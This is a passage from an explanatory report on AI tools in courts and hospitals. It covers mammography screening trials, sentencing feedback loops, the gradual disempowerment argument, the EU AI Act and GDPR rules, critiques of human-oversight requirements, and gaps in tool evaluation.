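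Staff who treat cancer with radiation have described the same worry about their own skills. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), researchers asked a couple of planners who normally used AI to prepare a treatment plan from scratch, and concluded that their skill had declined somewhat. The exercise was informal, so it is better evidence of what staff fear than of how much skill they have lost.

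### One radiologist instead of two

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this system or to one supported by AI. The software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

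*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group were each read by only one radiologist. For 1,000 women, that means about 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, which fits the 44% cut in reading work the trial measured. The table combines the final results with detection figures from *Augmentation or erosion*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
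|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found later, between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Most women no longer had their scans read by a second radiologist, yet the programme found more cancers with no more false alarms. Anyone who wants to keep people involved in every decision has to account for this result, because the purpose of the second reading was to catch cancers.

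The benefit to the women is less clear. The fall in later cancers could be due to chance. Even if the rate of later cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the share found at screening would have risen to 78.4%, because most of that rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Finding a dangerous cancer early can save a life, but some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It also did not test AI with two radiologists for every woman, which might have found even more cancers.

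Studies in Denmark and Germany have also reported higher detection with AI, though they were not randomised. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader, but not as a full replacement for radiologists.

Britain's shortage of radiologists gives it a strong reason to try software as a second reader in breast screening. The country has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2028, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* that a trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing software in place of the second reader. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes a trial of AI in breast screening but says that patients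 still need more radiologists now.

With a shortage like this, nobody has to lose a job, because the software does the work of people the health service never hired. That also makes the change hard to undo. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year and each radiologist can read 10,000 mammograms. Double reading needs 20 radiologists, and the Swedish arrangement needs 11. If nine retire and are not replaced, and the software then develops a serious fault, the remaining 11 can read every mammogram once but only a tenth of them twice until nine more radiologists are trained, which would take years.

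### From the official to the designer

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers changed the Dutch offices that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials once considered each case themselves and could make some exceptions. Later they filled in screens that led them through each case. Eventually computers decided nearly every case, and the remaining staff mostly maintained the system or answered questions from the public. Discretion moved to the lawyers, policy staff and programmers who turned the law into code, because they had to decide in advance what every vague word in the law meant.

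Most courts and hospitals have not gone that far, but the people who design their algorithms also have real power. Designers chose to require five people to confirm a Kentucky defendant's address, and to count only the first five years after a liver transplant. Each of these choices affected far more people than any one judge or surgeon could.

A written rule is at least easier to criticise than thousands of private hunches. But designers often settle political questions as if they were technical, and few people notice.

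Keeping a judge in charge may not stop human judgement from giving way. Morison and Harkens (2019) warn that semi-automated justice has its own problems once judges begin to think about cases in algorithmic terms. For example, a judge who receives a risk score at every hearing may come to see bail almost entirely as a question of risk, even when rejecting the score.

### When a tool learns from its own advice

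Decisions made now become training data for later tools. Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. The pattern arose because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that trusted the model might have sent such patients home. A tool's own advice can distort the data in the same way. If it flags patients as high risk and doctors then save them, the next version may rate similar patients as low risk.

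In sentencing, the likely effect is to slow change. Suppose software recommends the previous year's average sentence for a certain kind of theft, which is 20 months, and judges come to believe that 10 months is right. They compromise between the recommendation and their own view:

sentence = w × recommendation + (1 − w) × judges' own view

Here w is the weight that judges give the recommendation. The table shows the resulting sentences in months.

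| Weight on the recommendation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 15 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 19 | 18.1 | 15.9 | 13.5 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

As long as judges give their own view some weight, sentences eventually fall to 10 months. But if judges give the software 90% of the weight, sentences are still far above that after ten years, and thousands of people will have served longer than almost any judge thought right. The calculation also assumes that judges continue to think 10 months is right. New judges who learn what is normal from the software may come to think 20 months is right, and their judgement would then no longer bring sentences down.

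This could happen with the Chinese and Malaysian sentencing tools, which learned from past sentences, if courts retrain them on newer sentences. No known study has measured it in a court.

### Codified justice and lock-in

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman expect AI to change what people want from courts. They contrast equitable justice, in which a judge makes a moral judgement about the particular case, with codified justice, in which standard procedures give standard results. Machines are much better suited to codified justice. Re and Solow-Niederman argue that as courts use machines more, people will increasingly judge courts by speed and uniformity, which will make further use of AI look like progress.

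In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019), Rebecca Crootof worries that the law will stop developing. Judges update it partly by deciding that an old rule no longer fits. Software trained on old cases will tend to recommend the old answer, and judges who rely on it will make fewer of the new decisions that could be used to retrain it. In the sentencing example, a weight of 90% or 100% has this effect.

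John Danaher thinks the problem would remain even if the decisions got better. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he calls government by algorithm "algocracy" and argues that public decisions lose legitimacy when people can no longer understand them or take part in them. This describes Eric Loomis's position well, since the maker of COMPAS kept its workings secret. It applies much less to Kentucky's points table, which a defendant can add up by hand and which is easier to understand than the decision of a judge who gives no reasons.

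There is little evidence so far that AI has changed people's values. Codified justice is older than AI, and courts have moved away from it before, as they did with Harris County's bail schedule and the mandatory federal sentencing Guidelines.

Some senior judges still believe in equitable justice. Lord Sumption, a former UK Supreme Court judge, argues that "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important" in judging (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). He also thinks people will be less willing to accept an unfavourable decision from a machine. If so, public opinion will hold back the change that Re and Solow-Niederman predict. But their prediction is about attitudes after long use of AI, and he is describing current ones.

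### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the most general version of the case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument covers economies, cultures and governments, and does not depend on any AI system trying to seize power. It has roughly these premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people to do their work, and those people can object or refuse.
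2. AI will be able to do the work as well or better, at lower cost.
3. Competition and similar pressures will lead institutions to replace people with AI.
4. Laws, elections and other formal controls will not fully make up for the influence that people lose.
5. Institutions influence one another, so people cannot count on one to correct the others.

The conclusion is that people could lose control of their institutions, perhaps for good, through a series of steps that each looked sensible.

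The first premise holds for courts and hospitals. A judge who refuses to jail a government's critics protects everyone, and so does a nurse who reports a dangerous ward. The second premise is already close to true for the second reading of a mammogram, and AI now outperforms physicians on hard written cases. Whether it holds for sentencing is partly a moral question, because people disagree about what makes a sentence good.

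Competition is weaker here than in business, since defendants can't leave a slow court for a faster one, but backlogs and staff shortages can create similar pressure. Shenzhen's judges now handle so many cases that they would find it hard to go back to working without AI. American health insurers do compete, and the dispute over nH Predict is about whether one of them let software make its doctors' decisions.

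Formal controls have a mixed record. Britain changed its rule on children's heart transplants quickly but has been slow to revise the liver formula. In China, the officials who could limit courtroom software often gain more control over judges from it.

The fifth premise matters most for courts, because people rely on them to correct other institutions. The patients suing UnitedHealth need a judge who can examine how the company used its software. If judges depended on software they could not question, they would be a weaker check on other institutions. Nothing suggests that this has happened in the American courts hearing that case.

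The argument describes real pressures in courts and hospitals, but several of its premises are still predictions. It is also about whole societies, so both could keep relying on human judgement for a long time without refuting it.

### Fifty years of slow adoption

People have predicted the end of expert judgement for decades. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, recommended antibiotics about as well as infectious disease specialists, but hospitals never adopted it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years, but ten years later Britain has a shortage of radiologists.

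Hospitals also abandon tools. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) recounts that MD Anderson, an American cancer centre, let its contract for IBM's Watson program expire in 2017 before anyone had used the program on patients. Other tools survive in a weaker form, like Pennsylvania's sentencing tool, or go unused. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a study in which doctors could choose whether to turn on AI for a colonoscopy. The doctors turned it on in 52.1% of cases, and detection did not improve.

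This record is good evidence that tools like those don't quickly replace human judgement. It is weaker evidence about current AI, which Bedard already uses all the time. Current AI is far more capable, and doctors can use it without waiting for their hospital to buy and install anything.

New skills may also replace the old ones. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it. This worked because the technology kept improving. Surgeons who lost the old skill sooner would have struggled while patients still needed it.

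A more basic reply is that human judgement deserves protection only where it does better than the alternative or matters in itself. Few women would choose a second radiologist over a system that found more cancers. Spotting polyps unaided is valuable because it prevents cancer, so losing the skill does harm mainly when good software is unavailable or fails, or when doctors need the skill to notice its mistakes. A hospital could give doctors enough unaided practice for those situations and still let them use the software most of the time.

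Mercy is different because many people think it matters that a person grants it. A machine that perfectly predicted a judge's merciful decisions would not satisfy them, just as a perfect machine psychotherapist would not have satisfied Weizenbaum. People who care only about results will disagree, and long-term data cannot settle that part of the dispute.

### What long-run data would show displacement?

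Data could settle much of the rest. To measure the effect on skill, researchers would need to follow the same doctors for years, regularly test them with the software off, and test trainees in the same way. Gastronet, the Norwegian national register that supplied the data for the colonoscopy trial, is a good starting point. It records polyps and the reason for each examination, and links them to the endoscopist. If it also recorded whether AI was on, researchers could look for a gradual decline in skill across the country.

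Health services already count radiologists and vacancies. They would also need to track how many people could still read mammograms without help, since a fully staffed department may have few who can.

Power is harder to measure, and most of the figures cover only one point in time. The agreement rates for Spain's police and Catalonia's prisons each come from a single report. The US Sentencing Commission, by contrast, has published for decades how often judges depart from the recommended range and why. Few courts seem to publish anything similar about their tools.

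Even a yearly agreement rate would be ambiguous, because staff might agree more often with a tool that had improved. A prison could get a clearer answer by hiding the rating in a random sample of cases every year. These invented figures show how often staff reach the same rating as the tool:

| | Rating hidden | Rating shown |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80% | 90% |
| Year 10, if staff defer more | 80% | 99% |
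| Year 10, if staff and tool have come to think alike | 97% | 99% |

The last row would be the hardest to interpret, because the tool might have become more accurate or the staff might have learned to rate prisoners as it does. To find out which, the prison would have to compare the staff's unaided ratings with what the prisoners later did. No court, prison or hospital is known to have run a test like this over many years.

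## Can rules and design keep people in charge without losing consistency?

Lawmakers have made rules without waiting for long-run evidence about displacement. Most of these rules rely on one safeguard, requiring a person to make the final decision or at least supervise the tool.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems. In courts, these include systems that help a judge interpret the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. The Act's preamble guides how courts read the law but creates no duties of its own. *Recital 61* of the preamble says AI may support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". China's Supreme People's Court says much the same. In hospitals, AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety part of one, that an outside body must check before sale. That covers most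 software for reading scans.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias, and ignore or override the output. The court or hospital must give this job to people with suitable training and authority. But the Act doesn't require anyone to measure how many of a system's errors those people catch.

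The European Commission gives examples of which court software is high-risk. A system that drafts judgments, or suggests a result based on similar cases, is high-risk. Software that only transcribes hearings is not, but it may be if it also picks out the key arguments. A program that reads a judge's finished draft and lists facts the judge has not addressed is usually exempt, provided it doesn't suggest how to resolve them.

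The text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* also exempts tools that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, provided they do not materially influence the outcome. A yearly report on how judges' sentences differ would probably qualify, but an alert that delays a judgment, like Jiangsu's, probably would not.

The Act also leaves out systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A European court could therefore make something like the American sentencing grid binding without triggering any of these duties. The law regulates a kind of technology, even though a paper table can take away more discretion than a language model.

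None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for courts and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Only one of the standards had appeared by October. The regulation also weakened a duty on training. Organisations once had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support their learning. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and more time to comply doesn't address that objection.

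Medical devices may largely escape the AI Act's high-risk duties. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to a different part of the Act's product list (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025)). The high-risk duties don't apply directly to products in that part, so medical device law would have to supply any replacement. The association of Germany's TÜV testing companies warned in September 2026 that this amounted to an exit from the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026)). The concern is fair, even though the association's members earn money from testing products, because device law has no equivalent of Article 14's warning about automation bias.

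### When does a machine decide alone?

Article 22 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. On a literal reading, this right doesn't apply if an official approves each automated decision, even without reviewing the case.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The same reasoning might reach a medical or prison risk score that staff nearly always follow. Someone would still have to prove how strongly staff relied on the score, and a high agreement rate is not enough.

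Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". This tighter definition should cover decisions that an official merely clicks to approve. But the Act also lets organisations make more solely automated decisions, as long as they tell people, let them comment, and give them a way to contest the result and have a person step in. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so hospitals gain less freedom than most organisations.

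In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin court relied on the judge's discretion. It required reports containing a COMPAS score to carry written cautions, and said the score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

Some Indian courts have gone further. In July 2025 the Kerala High Court told the state's district courts not to use AI to reach findings, orders or judgments. The district courts must also record every other use of AI and how a person checked the output. A ban protects the judge's role, but it does not reduce the differences between judges.

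### Green's objection

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that nearly all of them assume people can tell when a tool is wrong, and that the evidence contradicts this assumption.

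The experiments with doctors showed that training and explanations don't solve this. Green also finds it odd that an agency buys a tool because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to correct its predictions. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

If oversight doesn't work, requiring it also makes a bad tool look safe and puts the blame on whoever was supposed to be watching. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

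Green thinks *Loomis* contains the same mistake. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so it has no purpose if it may only support a sentence the judge would have given anyway. This is a little unfair to the court, which allowed judges to use scores for other choices, such as the terms of probation or whether a low-risk offender could safely avoid prison. But it is a good objection to the court's reason for upholding Loomis's sentence.

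Green's alternative moves the scrutiny from the person at the screen to the institution that buys the tool. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, an agency would ask how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people | Only people |
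| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people |

In the top left and bottom right cells, people could use the algorithm where research showed that it improved their decisions. The agency would test the combination of person and tool, first on volunteers and then on practitioners. It would publish its case, get approval from the public or an elected body, and then keep monitoring overrides. Deciding whether to show mercy in sentencing belongs on the right of the table. The second reading of a mammogram is closer to the bottom left.

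One reply is that this puts the whole burden of proof on the algorithm. American asylum judges never had to show that their decisions were consistent before they could decide cases, and while an agency gathers evidence about a tool, applicants' outcomes still depend on which judge they get. Green says that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping the status quo, but people remain the default in three of the four cells.

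Public approval may not produce good tools either. Elected legislators wrote Kentucky's bail recommendations, but judges followed them less over time. In Pennsylvania, public opposition left the sentencing tool too weak to make a difference. Defendants are also a small and unpopular group of voters.

The evidence on overrides is also more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. In a study Green cites, staff using a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania overrode many of its errors. In one American city, about a tenth of bail judges outperformed their algorithm. An institution might do better to identify the people who can oversee a tool well than to assume that everyone can or that nobody can.

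### An opinion first, the tool second

Green suggests asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the tool's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues, whom Green cites, found in 2021 that designs like this made people less likely to follow wrong advice, although people liked them less. They protect human judgement by weakening the tool's pull, so they also weaken its power to standardise. Suppose two judges read the same file and the tool recommends 10 months:

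| Months in prison | Judge A | Judge B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Own view first, then moves a quarter of the way to 10 | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| Sees 10 first, and ends three-quarters of the way there | 9 | 11 | 2 |

If 10 months is right, both defendants get the better result when the judges see the tool first. If the tool has missed something and Judge A's 6 months is right, writing down an opinion first puts Judge A off by one month instead of three.

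A court or hospital could avoid some of the conflict between human control and consistency by treating the algorithm's answer and the judge's or doctor's as independent readings. When they agree, the case goes ahead, and when they differ by more than a set amount, a second judge or doctor reviews it without knowing which answer came from the algorithm. The recorded opinions would also show how much people differ unaided, which courts otherwise need special experiments to measure.

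People who make a decision before using an algorithm may still not stay open to correction. Liu and Li studied judges in Shenzhen who decide a case, have a language model draft the reasoning, and then revise it. Their study appears in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, Sargeant's (2026) review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British research charity. The judge is clearly in charge, but Liu and Li worry that the model will supply arguments for whatever the judge has already decided. When judges wrote out the reasons themselves, they had a chance to notice if those reasons didn't work.

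### Ranges and reasons

A range leaves more room for judgement than a single number. In the bank robbery example, the federal grid gave 57 to 71 months, so two judges could differ by 14 months without either departing from it. The federal experience suggests that a binding range can make decisions more consistent, but no known trial has tested whether advising judges with a range produces better sentences than advising them with a single number.

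What the range represents also matters. It might show how uncertain the prediction is, how much past sentences varied, or what the law permits. If courts used the spread of past sentences, a crime that judges had treated inconsistently would get a wide range, so the range would allow the most variation where sentencing was already least consistent.

Requiring people to give reasons when they depart from a tool's recommendation pushes them towards following it, because agreeing needs no explanation. The strength of that push depends on how much effort the explanation takes and who reads it, which is why Jiangsu's alerts deter departures much more than Kentucky's rule does. Some American agencies require a supervisor to approve overrides, a practice Green lists as something researchers should test.

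A court could remove the bias towards agreeing with an algorithm by requiring reasons in a random sample of cases, whether the judge accepts or rejects its advice. Suppose a judge has 60 cases a day and needs five extra minutes to explain a decision. Explaining ten randomly chosen decisions would take 50 minutes, the same as explaining ten rejections, but rejecting the advice would no longer take longer than accepting it. However, some people who lose because the judge rejected the advice would get no explanation. That would be unacceptable for prison sentences, so the judge should give reasons for every one.

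Published reasons can also make later decisions more consistent. If a judge explains why caring for a disabled parent justified a shorter sentence, other judges can apply the same reasoning in similar cases, and the tool's designers can consider adding caring responsibilities as a factor. The Malaysian High Court missed the chance to give this kind of guidance in Denis's case.

### Auditing the differences

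Regular audits interfere less with the person deciding than any of the other designs, because they leave individual decisions unchanged and only report the pattern afterwards. They may still make decisions more consistent, since the most consistent American asylum offices seem to have relied on training and supervisors' reviews.

But auditors can mistake good judgement for noise. Barale and colleagues, whose work Sargeant describes, looked for unfairness in 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions. They found differences by gender, age, judge and city, but their methods gave conflicting results and could not separate bias from legally justified differences. A noise audit avoids this problem by giving several judges the same file.

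How the results are used also matters. A judge who learns privately that colleagues would have given half the sentence can think about the difference. If the figure goes into a performance review, as it may in Jiangxi, the judge's safest course is to sentence near the average, even in an unusual case. Publishing results for whole courts while giving individual figures only to the judges concerned would keep most of the benefit. But it would also hide a persistently harsh judge from the public, which some people will find unacceptable.

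### Practice without the tool, and tests on local people

Practising without software helps doctors maintain their skills, but some patients get worse care as a result. Suppose a doctor does 1,000 colonoscopies a year, 100 of them with the software off, and the software raises detection by 8 percentage points. About eight patients a year would go home with growths the software would have helped to find, only because they came on a day when it was off. Practising on recorded videos would avoid this, but it would not train the doctor to steer the camera. Nobody knows how much practice is enough to maintain the skill.

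Solovey and colleagues, also cited by Sargeant, interviewed 12 British judges. Some similarly feared that relying on AI summaries and drafts would erode analytical skills, especially in the lower courts. To maintain these skills, a judge could write some judgments without AI, at little risk to the parties apart from delay.

Local validation means testing a tool on the people it will be used on. Epic's sepsis score showed why hospitals need this, but even with local testing, an overall result can hide worse performance for some groups. Justice Connect, an Australian charity, used a program to sort requests for free legal help. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.67 overall but 0.54 for older people. Sargeant found no British study that broke down a justice tool's performance by group.

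Small institutions cannot measure a tool's accuracy precisely on their own. If a hospital has 20 sepsis patients and the tool flags 12 of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. Hospitals would have to pool their results to narrow that range. Adjusting the tool locally also means that identical patients can again get different scores. A health service could keep one formula and publish any local changes to the alert level, so that everyone can at least see how hospitals differ.

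### Access and appeal

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly harms them. Defendants have this right because it covers the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes courts. Most patients don't, because it excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

A chance to test the tool is more useful than an explanation. A defence lawyer who can change one answer and see how the score changes may discover that an old missed court date raised it, and then check whether the record is right. Fixing wrong inputs makes decisions fairer and more consistent. But people with good lawyers will find more errors, so courts would need to give public defenders the same access and pay for the time to use it. Many newer tools are also hard to inspect. Of the 13 justice tools in Sargeant's review whose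 type of model was disclosed, 11 used a company's closed, general-purpose model, which outsiders can test but not look inside.

Green notes that a right to human review puts the work on people already harmed, many of whom won't know they can ask for it. According to the complaint about nH Predict, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. When so few appeal, outcomes depend partly on who has the energy to do it, which is another kind of unwarranted variation. An insurer or court could also send a random sample of refusals for review without waiting for a complaint.

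The reviewer should reach a view before seeing the score, or the appeal may only repeat the first decision. The reviewer also needs the power to change the result. The appeals panel for liver patients can add someone to the waiting list but cannot move them up. If a successful appeal would give one patient a liver that another would have received, the panel should have to consider the other patient too, even though nobody represents them.

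### Does anyone check?

These designs are useful only if someone finds out whether they work. Sargeant found 45 AI tools in civil, family and administrative justice in the UK, 27 of them in live use. Thirty-eight of the 45 had no published evaluation, including one whose evaluation was still in progress. Of the seven published evaluations, governments did three, on their own tools, academics did three, and a supplier paid for the other. Unpublished evaluations may exist, and many of the tools do routine jobs such as transcription, where the risks are smaller.

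The developers of 17 tools said a person reviews the output, the developers of 10 said nobody does, and the rest were unclear. Sargeant found no British evaluation that tested whether such review works, and no study that measured what happened to people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process. Green's complaint about oversight policies therefore still applies to British courts in 2026.

The Ministry of Justice's *AI action plan for justice* (2025) sets out a three-year approach, "Scan, Pilot, Scale", to making justice in England and Wales swifter, fairer and more accessible. As the law firm Peters & Peters (2025) reads the plan, AI would be used more the further a task is from a judge's decision. This sounds like a sensible way to protect human judgement, and the 12 tools that Sargeant found in courts and tribunals all work behind the scenes.

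However, it is not always obvious which tasks are far from the decision. In September 2025 a tax tribunal judge reported using Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the parties' documents, while doing all the evaluation personally. Tomlinson and colleagues asked 1,186 people in the UK about a similar arrangement in a benefits tribunal. Among those told that AI had summarised the papers, 21.7% agreed that the process ensured fairness, compared with 57.9% of those told about the ordinary process. In a second experiment, with 1,242 people, AI summaries of the hearing lowered the figure from 23.3% to 14.5%. Both experiments found a drop, but they are hard to compare because the two ordinary processes got such different ratings.

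These people were judging a story, and may feel differently about a real case that ends a year sooner. Opinion also varies by country. A survey of 2,246 Kenyans found no significant difference in how legitimate they considered a ruling when the judge's clerk was an AI. In Germany, Ludwig and colleagues found that the public became more willing to accept AI in sentencing after reading how unequal sentences were. Judges, who already knew about the inequality, did not change their minds. People may accept less human involvement if they believe it will bring them more equal treatment, which is a reason to measure whether they get it.

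Sargeant's review mostly leaves out the criminal courts. Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026) reports another 70 tools in use, on trial or in development across policing and criminal justice in England and Wales, and warns that adoption is outpacing the rules. A ministry that scans, pilots and then scales AI tools could require a published evaluation before scaling them. The evaluation would need to measure errors that staff failed to catch and differences between courts, as well as the time saved. Such trials are practical. Sargeant found one evaluation in progress, a randomised trial of a chatbot that gives housing advice in London, with results due in spring 2027.
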